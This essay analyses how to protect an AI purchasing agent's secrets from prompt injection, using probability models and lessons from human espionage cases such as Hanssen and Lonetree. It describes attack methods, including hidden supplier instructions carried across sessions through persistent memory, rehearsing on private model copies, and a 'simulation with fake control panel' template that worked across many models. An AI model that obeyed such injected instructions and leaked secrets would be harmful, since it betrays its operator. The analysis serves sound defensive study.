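Meta could answer that an ordering system is a sensitive system, so this agent does have [B]. The rule would then cover the worst cases, but whether an agent has [B] would depend on someone's judgment of what counts as sensitive, and the rule still wouldn't prevent the abusive mail. The text of Meta's post also claims less than the diagram. It says only that the rule avoids the highest-impact consequences of prompt injection, and it lists spam, agents' mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems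 that the rule does not solve. Willison's objection is right about the word "safe" but does not refute this narrower claim.

The other pairs can also fail. An agent with [A] and [B] can't send anything out, but it can still give the purchasing manager the false report about damp conditions. Meta considers misinformation a less serious outcome, which may be true for a travel assistant but is doubtful for an agent whose only job is to advise on what to buy. An agent with [B] and [C] receives no input from strangers, but it can still attach the wrong file or misbehave unprompted, and the filter meant to exclude strangers may fail. Meta's example of this pair is a coding agent that filters its data by author. mbgsec doubts that this would work, because programmers don't sign most of their code changes.

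Meta counts properties within a single session, and mbgsec asks whether "state" includes the agent's own notes. If it doesn't, an instance with [A] and [B] could read a supplier's hidden instruction and the maximum price on Monday and save both to persistent memory. On Tuesday, an instance with [B] and [C] could open the notes, which appear to come from a trusted source, and carry out the instruction. Each session would have only two properties. Lampson's requirement that a confined program keep no memory between calls would prevent this, as would a gateway that labeled the notes with everything the Monday instance had read.

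## How risk changes with the number of contacts, copies and compartments

The strict rules of information-flow theory would stop the purchasing agent from doing its job. If the operator makes an exception and relies on the model to resist manipulation, which it usually but not always does, the operator can aim for a low probability of losing the secret but can't guarantee its safety.

### Repeated contacts

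Let *p* be the per-contact success rate and *n* the number of hostile contacts. The agent resists one contact with probability 1 − *p*. If the contacts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds of another, it resists all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each hostile contact has a probability *p* = 0.001 of succeeding, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 contacts and about an 86.5 percent chance in 2,000. To keep the risk under 1 percent, the operator can allow at most 10 contacts. When the total risk is small, it is close to *n* times *p*, where *n* is the number of contacts, so an agent that is ten times as resistant can have about ten times as many contacts at the same risk.

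The operator rarely knows which contacts are hostile, but software can count all contacts, so a limit on the total sets a firm maximum for *n*, the number of hostile ones. Without a limit, the attacker chooses *n*, and sending more messages takes little effort. In *The Digital Case Officer*, a study of AI in espionage, the American think tank SCSP expects AI to manage hundreds of recruitment conversations at once, which no human officer could do.

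The limit has to cover the length of contacts as well as their number, because a 60-page quote counts as one contact but can contain many separate attacks. It also has to cover every instance that holds the same secret. If ten instances know the maximum price for motors and each reads ten hostile emails, that adds up to 100 contacts, and the risk of a leak is 9.5 percent.

In published tests, attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol of 3.1 percent after one attempt and 20.0 percent within 15, where independent attempts would give 38 percent. For the older Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported 17.8 percent after one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th, where the formula predicts near-certain success.

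The likely reason is that these figures average over scenarios that are easy to attack and ones that are hard. If attacks succeed 20 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half, the average for one attempt is 10 percent, but the overall success rate can never pass 50 percent, however long the attacker continues. This limit is little help to an operator with one agent doing one job, because that job may be one of the easy ones. The formula seems to be more accurate within a single setting. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) found that repeated attempts on a small open model were close to independent, although resending one identical prompt worked less well. Still, in a tiny test in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), a prompt that had failed to extract a secret in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attacker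 could repeat it up to 15 times.

A cruder calculation, which doesn't require the contacts to be independent, is to add up their success rates. The probability that at least one attack succeeds can't exceed that sum, so ten contacts with a success rate of 0.001 each carry at most a 1 percent risk in total. But each rate must include every way an attack through that contact could succeed, and testers know only the ways they have found.

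### Shared weaknesses and rehearsal

Let *q* be the probability that the attacker knows a wording that always works on this model. If so, the first contact is enough. If not, the earlier formula applies. The total risk is

*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

The table uses *p* = 0.001 and compares no shared weakness with *q* = 0.02.

| Hostile contacts | Risk with *q* = 0 | Risk with *q* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
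| 1 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 11.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 86.8% |

*q* accounts for most of the risk to an agent under a strict contact limit, but it hardly matters for one that reads thousands of hostile messages. The limit of ten contacts that kept the total risk under 1 percent now leaves it at about 3 percent, and only a complete ban can bring it below 2 percent.

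Copies of a model make *q* a more serious concern for agents than for people. A foreign intelligence service that wants to know what would tempt a particular officer has to try it on that officer, who may report the approach. An attacker targeting the purchasing agent can buy access to the same model and practice on that, and the failed attempts won't appear in the manufacturer's logs.

Practice also gives the attacker better information. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), 16 AI agents searched for attacks in teams that shared notes and a ranking of their best attempts. They could make up to 320 attempts per scenario. After each one, they received a score based on whether the target had called the tool they wanted and how closely the details matched, so they could improve on a near miss. A supplier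 gets no such score from the manufacturer's agent but can compute one by practicing on a private copy.

A rehearsed attack doesn't always work a second time, because a model's output is partly random. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a public contest with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. When they reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Suppose a supplier makes 2,000 attempts on a private copy with *p* = 0.001. The chance of finding at least one that works is 86.5 percent. If that attack works again half the time, the first email to the real agent has about a 43 percent chance of succeeding, compared with the 0.1 percent the manufacturer assumed when it set the limit at ten.

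That example favors the attacker, because a real attacker would also need to reproduce the agent's instructions and tools. Contest participants saw the whole preceding conversation and were told which action to cause. Keeping an agent's setup confidential should therefore make rehearsal less useful, but we can't estimate how much from the contest.

For most of the contest, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts, as expected if *p* were constant. But successes against two models, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, jumped when participants found templates that exploited a shared weakness and worked broadly. In the most successful template, participants told the agent that it was inside a simulation and gave it a fake control panel. With minor changes of wording, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

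### Dividing secrets and dividing contacts

Suppose the manufacturer has 100 secret prices for different parts, and 2,000 hostile messages arrive over a year. It could give all the prices to one agent or split them among ten agents, with ten prices each. If we ignore shared weaknesses for now and keep *p* = 0.001, the results depend on which agents read the messages. The expected loss in the table is the average number of prices lost if the same year happened many times.

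| Arrangement | Chance of losing anything | Expected loss | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, 2,000 contacts | 86.5% | 87 prices | 86.5% |
| Ten agents, each with all 2,000 contacts | over 99.9% | 87 prices | 23% |
| Ten agents, each with 200 contacts | 86.5% | 18 prices | about 1 in 26 million |

If all ten agents read the same mailbox, dividing the prices among them leaves the expected loss at 87, because each agent is as likely to fail as the single agent was. A total loss becomes less likely, but some loss becomes almost certain. The expected loss falls to 18 only if the manufacturer also divides the contacts, for example by having software send motor suppliers' mail to the motor agent and bearing suppliers' mail to the bearing agent. Even then, the chance of losing something remains 86.5 percent, because each of the 2,000 messages still reaches an agent that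 knows a secret.

The figure of 1 in 26 million is also the least reliable, because it assumes that ten copies of one model fail independently, and they may not. With *q* = 0.02, the expected loss rises only from 18 prices to 20, but the chance of losing everything rises to 1 in 50.

Compartments of people can share a weakness too. According to later press accounts, around 2010 the CIA lost sources in several countries who had never met but had used the same flawed communications system.

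### Using different models

The obvious remedy is to run a different model in each compartment. Suppose the manufacturer could find ten models whose weaknesses were unrelated, each with *q* = 0.02. The chance that all ten have a weakness would be negligible, but the chance that at least one does would be 18 percent. The expected loss from such weaknesses would be two prices whether the company used one model or ten, since a 2 percent chance of losing 100 prices gives the same average loss as ten separate 2 percent chances of losing ten. Using different models would protect the company against a catastrophe but make small losses more frequent. That would be worthwhile for a spy service and perhaps pointless for a buyer of motors. It also means using some models that are less resistant than the best one available, which raises *p* in their compartments.

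Using different models helps more when they guard the same secret and an attacker has to defeat all of them. The manufacturer might require models from two vendors to approve every outgoing message, much as Martin and Mercer suggest. If each model misses 1 percent of leaks and their mistakes are independent, both miss one leak in 10,000, but the second model adds nothing if they always miss the same leaks.

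Evidence on ordinary mistakes suggests that different models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more highly correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differ. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Extra copies of one model are a poor substitute for a second model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated that ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

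Attacks show a similar pattern. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) searched separately for attacks on seven models, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. Attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, in 314 tasks, and in 284 of those they also succeeded against all six other models. If the models had failed independently at their individual rates, all six would be expected to fail in at most about 130 of the 314. Some tasks were evidently easier to attack whatever the model.

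In the contest, the 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model there, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus. So an attacker who develops attacks against the strongest model may be able to beat the weaker ones with little extra work, but a strong model can still stop attacks developed on a weak one.

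Even partial independence can reduce failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program would fail on different inputs. They had 27 programmers write the same missile-defense program and found that the versions failed together far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected under independence. Yet when they grouped the programs in threes and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the groups never failed.

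Those inputs were random, whereas an attacker facing such a group would look for one of the 429 cases and use it every time. A program that fails two-thirds less often on random inputs is more reliable, but that is weak evidence of how long a determined supplier would need to find a message that gets past both of the manufacturer's models.

### How compartments should communicate

Compartments have to exchange some information, or nobody could compare the six suppliers' quotes. *The Influence of Secrecy on the Communication Structure of Covert Networks* (Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers, 2008) studies a similar problem in terrorist organizations, whose members must coordinate without exposing one another. It models an organization as a graph, with members as points and communication links as lines, and uses bargaining theory to balance efficiency against secrecy.

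*A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) describes a theory in which the best network has the highest product of efficiency and secrecy. Efficiency is the number of pairs of members divided by the sum of the shortest distances between them. It is higher when messages pass through fewer people, and equals 1 when everybody talks to everybody. Secrecy is the average share of the organization that stays hidden after the authorities catch one member.

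Suppose a network has ten members who are equally likely to be caught, and let *r* be the probability that a caught member exposes any given direct contact. In a complete network, where everyone talks to everyone, efficiency is 1 and secrecy is 0.9(1 − *r*). In a star, where nine members talk only to a central one, 9 pairs are one step apart and 36 pairs are two steps apart, so efficiency is 45/81, or about 0.56. Secrecy is 0.9 − 0.18*r*, because members have only 1.8 direct contacts on average. When *r* = 0.2, efficiency times secrecy is 0.72 for the complete network and 0.48 for the star. When *r* = 0.8, the products are 0.18 and 0.42. They are equal at *r* = 0.5.

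However, the central member of a star network is an obvious target. When Lindelauf, Borm and Hamers let a member's risk of exposure depend on their position in the network, the best designs resembled cell structures, with small groups joined by few links.

The natural design for the manufacturer is a star, in which six instances each read one supplier's mail and a central instance compares the quotes. The theory suggests paying attention to *r*, which here is the chance that a manipulated instance can compromise the next one. If the six can pass on only a price and a delivery date in a fixed format, *r* should be low, but if they pass on free text, one supplier's hidden instruction could reach the central instance and, through it, the other five.

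The comparison is less useful when instances share a weakness. In the theory, exposure spreads along links, so removing links contains it. But an outsider can use a shared weakness to attack every instance directly, and then the shape of the network hardly matters. The theory is also difficult to test on people. *In the Shadow of Silence* (2025) points out that observing a covert network conflicts with how it operates, and that researchers have paid little attention to the resulting biases. If known networks look like cells, that may be because cells work well or because investigators found only parts of something larger.

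### Rationing risk: the JASON proposal

In 2004 the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, proposed replacing the classification system's fixed rules with limits on acceptable risk. It made the proposal in *Horizontal Integration*, a report for the Defense Department whose main passages appear in Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004). The government would first decide how many secret and top secret documents it could tolerate losing each year, and what probability it would accept of losing a particular source. These limits have to be above zero because every operation carries some risk. The government would then share information more widely until the risk reached the limits. JASON thought the aim should be to maximize the flow of information within a tolerable risk, and that trying to minimize risk was a mistake.

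The report also proposed measuring the risk of each transaction, not only the damage a document could do. According to the report, as quoted in The Washington Times (2004), showing a document once on a secure screen is safer than handing over a paper copy, but the existing system had no "knob" for trading security against operational needs. William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system, broadly agreed with the criticism. But he distinguished the battlefield from the Washington bureaucracy and said that changes after September 11 had already given agencies more flexibility in emergencies.

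JASON counted risk in tokens. One token might stand for the risk when an average person with a secret clearance views one document on a screen for one day. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007), a paper from IBM and the Defense Department, noted that JASON's report gave no way to calculate a token's value. The paper defined risk as the probability of damage times the value of that damage. Its system allows low-risk requests, refuses high-risk ones and counts those in between against each person's line of risk credit. In theory, the organization's total exposure can't exceed the sum of the credit lines.

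A contact limit could work the same way. Suppose a leaked maximum price would cost the manufacturer $5 on each of 2,000 motors, or $10,000. Ten more hostile contacts at *p* = 0.001 add about 1 percentage point to the risk of a leak, an expected loss of about $100. If hearing from a seventh supplier would probably save $500, the company should read that supplier's mail. A rule that minimized contacts would miss that saving. The gateway could, for example, count an approved supplier's email as one unit and an unknown website as ten, and stop the agent from reading more when the order reached its limit.

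The budget must stay outside the agent's control, since a manipulated agent would use whatever remained for the attacker. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* makes a related criticism, that malicious users may do their damage before any mitigating step takes effect. An agent can do such damage within seconds of reading a malicious email, for instance by sending a file.

The token transfers badly to software. Cheng and colleagues compare risk estimates to insurance premiums, which work because most policyholders don't have their accidents on the same day. Similarly, an "average" cleared person is meaningful because a service employs thousands of people who mostly fail separately. A thousand copies of one model are more likely to fail together, like houses on one flood plain. With *q* = 0.02, the first hostile email carries a risk of 2.1 percent, so a gateway that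 counted it as 0.1 percent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 20.

Cheng and colleagues call their probabilities guesses. They argue that every access policy is a guess about future behavior, and that it is better to write the guess down and adjust it with experience. Such guesses are reasonable for deciding which of two sources is riskier, but they don't make the total a limit on what the organization can lose.

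### Why an unmeasured success rate gives no bound

With a limit of ten hostile contacts, the risk is 1 percent if *p* is 0.001, 65 percent if it is 0.1 and 99.9 percent if it is 0.5. An operator who doesn't know *p* can tell that ten contacts are safer than twenty, but not how risky ten are.

Even when every attack in a test fails, *p* may still be large enough to matter over repeated contacts. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By a standard rule of thumb, zero successes in *N* independent trials shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the true rate is below about 3/*N*. Counting each scenario as one trial, that upper bound is 2.3 percent, and ten contacts at that rate would carry a 21 percent risk. The bound is higher for smaller tests. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt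 Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), the 95 percent interval for zero successes in 20 trials reached 16.1 percent.

A tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to show that *p* is below 0.001. Allowing 2,000 contacts at a total risk of 1 percent would require a *p* of about five in a million, and showing that takes about 600,000 attempts without a success. Researchers are working on methods that need fewer attempts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, where plain sampling is infeasible. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses about 1,000 test queries to forecast what may happen in 100,000, though its forecasts can be sensitive to the choice of test queries.

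More trials don't solve the main problem, which is that an attacker doesn't draw messages at random from the tester's collection. In one set of runs by Kurakin and colleagues, three weaker models attacked Gemini 4 Argon in 100 scenarios, with up to 150 attempts at each, and never succeeded. Gemini 4 Argon, attacking itself, succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 with the full budget. The researchers had turned off Google's defenses outside the model, so these are not rates for the deployed product. But a tester with only the three weaker attackers would have seen thousands of failures in a row and concluded that *p* was close to zero.

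There is no test for *q*, the probability that somebody has, or will soon have, a wording the operator hasn't seen, because an operator who knew the wording would block it. Nobody yet knows what share of an agent's contacts is hostile either, or how strongly the failures of two models are related when a capable attacker is working against both.

Need-to-know, at least, limits the loss whatever *p* and *q* turn out to be.

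## Espionage statistics: how cleared people came to pass secrets

A contact limit works only against leaks that begin with an outsider's approach. Nobody has a long enough record of AI agents to say what share of their leaks begin that way, but there is such a record for people. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department founded in 1986 after the arrest of the Navy spy John Walker, has collected cases of espionage by Americans ever since. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), the fourth report on this collection, describes 209 people.

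### What the database contains

PERSEREC's coders worked from press accounts, biographies and other published material. For each person, they recorded the job, the clearance, the apparent motives, and how the spying began and ended. They included people convicted of espionage, as well as those who defected, died or pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, if the evidence of espionage was clear. They also included failed attempts, such as that of a sailor who sold documents to an FBI agent posing as a Russian.

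Herbig sorted the 209 people into three cohorts by the year they began spying, not the year they were arrested. The percentages for how they started exclude two people because PERSEREC could not establish how those two began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteers | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruits of a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
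| Recruits of family or friends | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| No clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Money as sole or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Divided loyalties as sole or main motive | 22% | 18% | 35% |
| Intercepted before passing anything | 9% | 39% | 28% |
| Spied for five years or more | 37% | 26% | 18% |

In Herbig's summary of the latest cohort, 60 percent volunteered and 40 percent were recruited. Foreign intelligence services recruited 60 percent of the recruits, and family or friends recruited the other 40 percent. Foreign services therefore recruited 16 of the 66 people whose route is known, so limits on their approaches directly address about a quarter of the cohort.

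William Kampiles was a typical volunteer from an earlier cohort. He resigned from the CIA in the 1970s after a poor evaluation, took a manual for a spy satellite with him, and sold it to a Soviet attaché in Greece for $3,000. A contact limit also forbids volunteers like Kampiles from approaching a foreign power, but it is unlikely to deter someone who has already decided to risk decades in prison.

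### Why the true share could be higher or lower than a quarter

Some of the "family or friends" were working for a foreign service. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) puts George Trofimoff in that group, although the boyhood stepbrother who recruited him was a Russian Orthodox archbishop and a KGB agent. If we count every recruit in the latest cohort, the share rises to 27 of 66, or 41 percent.

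Contact limits probably would not have stopped many of these extra cases. Ana Montes, who became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba, began spying through Marta Velazquez, an American she met in graduate school. Cuba had recruited Velazquez the year before. A rule about foreigners gave Montes no reason to be wary of a fellow American student.

Other cases suggest that even a quarter is too high. Larry Wu-tai Chin spied for China for 33 years and was one of four people in the database who may have earned $1 million or more. He apparently began working for the Chinese Communists as a student in the 1940s, years before he joined the CIA. Glenn Shriver, a recent graduate living in China, answered an advertisement in 2004 for people to write political papers. His Chinese contacts paid him $70,000 while he applied to the State Department and then the CIA, and the FBI arrested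 him before he got access to anything. Neither man held an American clearance when he was first approached, so no rule for cleared staff applied to him.

Like Shriver, 29 of the 67 people in the latest cohort had no clearance when they began. Over the whole period, 62 people had none. Of these, 21 relied on an accomplice with access, 16 passed unclassified information and 10 sold what they remembered from earlier jobs. The tables give clearance and recruitment separately, so they don't show how many of the 16 people in the latest cohort recruited by foreign services held clearances. If all of them did, they would be 43 percent of the cohort's 37 people known to have been cleared, but the true figure could be much lower.

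### Checking against the earlier reports

In 2002, Herbig and Wiskoff found much the same division among 150 people, of whom 64 percent had volunteered and 22 percent had been recruited by foreign services. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because most of the people are in both samples.

The older report is more useful for comparing how often recruits and volunteers succeeded. Of the 32 people whom foreign services recruited, 31 passed information, compared with 62 percent of volunteers. Many volunteers were young servicemen who telephoned or walked into an embassy that the FBI was watching, whereas foreign services assessed their recruits beforehand and often gave them training and a camera. *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II* (Wood and Wiskoff, 1992) reported the same pattern in the first 117 cases, where 40 of 43 recruits succeeded. The share of foreign-service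 recruits in the 2002 data rises from 22 to 28 percent if we count only people who passed information.

Recruits also seem to take longer to come to light. The percentages in the 2002 report imply that about 45 volunteers and 7 people recruited by foreign intelligence services began spying in the 1980s. By 2017 Herbig counted 47 volunteers and 15 recruits for the same decade. Part of the increase in recruits may come from PERSEREC's decision to include more people charged as unregistered foreign agents, but late discovery must explain some of it. Velazquez, for example, began in 1983, and prosecutors did not unseal the indictment until 2013.

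If the cases that began after 1990 surface in the same way, the quarter will grow. The same delay makes the fall in long spying careers less reassuring. Only 18 percent of the latest cohort spied for five years or more, down from 37 percent in the first, which Herbig calls heartening. But the table can't include spies who began in 2005 and haven't been caught, and they have the longest careers.

### Motives

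In most of these cases the person seems to have had a motive already, whereas limits on contact make the most sense when the outsider supplies it. Money was the sole or main motive for 37 percent of the latest cohort, divided loyalties for 35 percent and resentment, usually of an employer, for 15 percent. Coercion was the main motive for five people in the first cohort and for nobody since. Herbig attributes the change to the end of Communist rule in Eastern Europe, where the Soviets had been able to threaten people's relatives, and to growing acceptance of homosexuality, which had been grounds for blackmail.

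Herbig's summary also gives 28 percent for money, but that is a share of the 134 motives that coders assigned to the 67 people, many of whom had several. Money was a motive for 37 people, or 55 percent.

Contact limits are best suited to the motive Herbig calls ingratiation, the wish to please a particular person. It played some part for 6 of the 68 people in the first cohort and 22 of the 67 in the latest. But not all of them were trying to please an outsider. Rosario Ames was helping her husband Aldrich, and Nathaniel Nicholson was helping his father, a former CIA officer who wanted to sell more secrets from prison.

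All of these figures depend on how coders interpreted press reports and court statements, and Herbig warns that spies tend to see their motives favorably after an arrest.

### What a list of known spies cannot show

The database includes only people whom the authorities identified and discussed in public, so the number of cases depends on policy as well as on the amount of spying. Until the mid-1970s the government often preferred to neutralize spies quietly, because a trial could expose more secrets. Then it began to prosecute more of them, and Congress passed laws on surveillance and on handling secrets in court. Herbig and Wiskoff attribute the threefold increase in public cases in the 1980s partly to these changes.

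The database also has no comparison group of people who held secrets and kept them. In the 2002 data, foreign services had recruited about two fifths of the 66 spies with foreign attachments, such as relatives or business abroad, but only 6 percent of the other 84. This shows whom foreign services approached among people who became spies, but it can't show how dangerous a foreign relative is, because a great many loyal employees have one. Herbig and Wiskoff make the same point about security concerns in general. Eighty percent of the spies had shown at least one of the behaviors or conditions that clearance rules treat as warning signs, but these are so common among cleared people, and espionage is so rare, that they cannot predict it. In the 1990s about two Americans a year are known to have begun spying, while the Defense Department alone had 2.1 million clearances in force in 2000.

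The main limitation of these data for judging contact limits is that nobody counted the recruitments the rules prevented. If the existing rules had no effect after 1990, foreign services would have recruited the same 16 people without them. If the rules stopped nine recruitments out of ten, there would have been 160 recruits without them, about three quarters of all cases. The database would look identical either way. The quarter of known cases that involved recruitment is therefore the share that tighter limits might still reduce, not a measure of what the present limits have achieved.

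### Bans on relationships

In 2011 Benjamin Bishop, who was 59, met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defense conference, and they became lovers. He was soon working as a contractor at US Pacific Command in Hawaii, and he answered her research questions with classified information, some of it about nuclear war plans and early-warning radar. His clearance allowed him to have contact with foreigners as long as he reported it, but he hid the affair by writing a masculine version of her name on the reporting forms. Newspapers called it a honey trap, but prosecutors never charged the student.

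A stricter rule would have forbidden the relationship altogether. In the 1980s, the US embassy in Moscow barred its Marine guards from fraternizing with Soviet citizens. One guard, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, still began an affair with Violetta Seina, a Soviet translator at the embassy. She introduced him to a KGB officer called "Uncle Sasha," and he gave the officer information about the building and American intelligence officers. Lonetree confessed in December 1986, after a transfer to Vienna, and a court-martial convicted him of espionage the next year.

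The case shows that a ban can fail, but we can't estimate how often from one case. We would need to know how many guards obeyed the rule and how many of those would otherwise have had an affair that the KGB could use. The embassy also undermined the ban by employing Soviet staff in the building the Marines guarded. Once Lonetree had broken the rule, he had a reason to keep quiet about everything that followed.

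The United States adopted a similar ban in China in January 2025. The ban, which the Associated Press reported that April, forbids American government personnel there, their family members and contractors with clearances from having romantic or sexual relationships with Chinese citizens. People already in such a relationship can apply for an exemption, but if they are denied, they must end the relationship or leave their post. An earlier, narrower ban covered relationships with Chinese guards and support staff at the American missions, and personnel had to report other intimate contacts.

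Past cases suggest that the ban would have covered few spies. Only 12 people in Herbig's latest cohort began spying outside the United States, 5 of them in Asia. Even if all five had been government staff in China who had relationships with Chinese citizens, the ban would have applied to only 7 percent of the cohort. It would not have applied to Bishop, who was in Hawaii. The ban may still be worthwhile, since a single well-placed spy can do enormous damage and the embassy in Beijing is an obvious target.

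Public case counts could hardly show whether limiting exposure works. Intelligence services from all foreign countries combined are known to have recruited 16 Americans in 26 years, or about six per decade. Suppose a new rule for all cleared staff halved that rate, and the next decade produced three cases. If recruitments are independent, the chance of three or fewer in a decade would be about 15 percent even if the rule did nothing. A ban covering a single country would affect even fewer cases, and some recruits would not be discovered for twenty years.

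### Approaches through networking sites

The rules on relationships date from when foreign intelligence officers had to meet their targets in person. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2021 that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals on professional networking sites over five years. In October 2023 its director general, Ken McCallum, said Chinese agents had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

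Recruiters usually offer a job or a consulting fee, as they did before the internet. Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman working for a Chinese handler, paid a retired Air Force officer named James Fondren $800 to $1,500 apiece for "opinion papers." Fondren kept writing them after he returned to a government job with a Top Secret clearance, and some contained classified information. A networking site lets a recruiter make the same offer to thousands of people who have listed their employers and skills.

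MI5's figures count the people approached but not how many of them went on to betray anything. If one approach in a thousand worked, 20,000 approaches would produce 20 recruits, more than the 16 people foreign services are known to have recruited in the much larger United States since 1990. If one in a million worked, they would probably produce none.

The American database doesn't show which is closer to the truth, because it puts all recruits in a single category, however the recruiter found them. Its table lists the internet as the starting point for six people in the latest cohort, but they were volunteers looking for a recipient, such as the Navy signalman Hassan Abujihaad, who wrote to a jihadist website in London.

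MI5 responded with a publicity campaign, Think Before You Link, which urged people to check who was behind a profile before accepting it. The campaign offered advice but didn't block the contact itself. The number of approaches shows that the problem is large, but measuring whether the advice helps would require comparing people who received it with people who didn't.

### Recruits, volunteers and AI agents

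Manipulating an AI agent resembles recruiting a person. Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst and another of Kuo's sources, thought his information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was sending it to mainland China. Intelligence officers call this a false flag. A supplier who falsely tells an AI purchasing agent that the manager has approved sharing the budget is using much the same deception. The supplier needs only one sentence, whereas Kuo also paid for restaurant meals and trips to Las Vegas.

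An agent that leaks unprompted is more like a volunteer, and limiting its contacts does not stop it. The value of a limit therefore depends on the share of leaks caused by manipulation. Suppose a limit halves the number of successful manipulations and affects nothing else. If manipulation causes a quarter of all leaks, as foreign recruitment does among the known human cases, the limit prevents one leak in eight. If manipulation causes 90 percent of leaks, the limit prevents 45 percent. The higher share may be closer to the truth for a purchasing agent, which has no gambling debts or grudge against its employer and regularly reads messages from strangers. But that is a guess, and an agent with poorly chosen goals could leak more often unprompted than under attack.

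The human cases also suggest where a limit on an agent's contacts might fail. Kuo was a naturalized American, so a rule about contact with foreign citizens would have missed him. Similarly, a list of approved suppliers won't stop an attacker who takes over an approved supplier's mailbox, or a stranger whose message a colleague forwards. Chin was recruited before he had any secrets to protect. An untrusted party could also influence an agent with persistent memory before it holds a secret, so the operator would have to count contacts from earlier sessions too, or clear the memory before giving the agent the maximum price.

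A contact limit is easier to enforce and test on an agent than on an embassy guard. Lonetree could break the ban whenever he was off duty, but an agent never receives mail that the gateway refuses to deliver, so the failure in Moscow is poor evidence against limits that software enforces. An operator can also create the comparison group that PERSEREC lacks. It can run a thousand copies of the purchasing agent with a contact limit and a thousand without, expose both groups to the same attackers, and count how many in each group give away the price.

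## Case reports on need-to-know and compartmentation

Need-to-know and compartmentation should reduce how much a traitor can hand over, though they can't stop anyone from turning traitor. No service has tested this by giving half its officers narrow access and half wide access. The nearest thing to a test is the official inquiry after a serious betrayal, in which investigators reconstruct what one person could open, what the job required and what the service lost.

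### Robert Hanssen and the FBI's case files

Robert Hanssen spent most of his FBI career in Soviet counterintelligence. He volunteered to Soviet military intelligence in 1979 and spied on and off until his arrest in February 2001. He delivered about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks and received some $600,000 in cash and diamonds. The main public accounts are *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002), by the Commission for Review of FBI Security Programs (the Webster Commission), and *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General.

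The FBI had to follow the same need-to-know rule as other agencies, and from 1995 it had software that could enforce it. The Automated Case Support system (ACS) stored the records of all investigations, up to the secret level. Every employee held a top secret clearance, and most could log in. But whoever opened a case could restrict it to the people working on it or to the office where it began, and for some kinds of case the software applied a restriction automatically. If an employee without access searched for certain counterintelligence cases, the search returned nothing and the agent in charge received an alert, called a silent hit. The Webster Commission concluded that the restrictions seemed to work when people used them properly.

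FBI staff often did not restrict files as they should have, and Hanssen opened about 500 files that needed tighter restrictions. A specialist at one FBI facility estimated that half the agents she supported had never heard of the restrictions. Once she told them, they asked her to restrict about half of their cases. Staff also filed some documents under both a restricted investigation and an unrestricted administrative heading, where anyone could read them. Even a properly restricted document often had a summary that all users could read, and Hanssen found these summaries "very revealing." As a headquarters supervisor, he could also open cases that field offices had restricted to themselves. Senser (2002), testifying to the Senate as the FBI's security chief, said that Hanssen did not need to hack the system because his legitimate permissions let him browse it.

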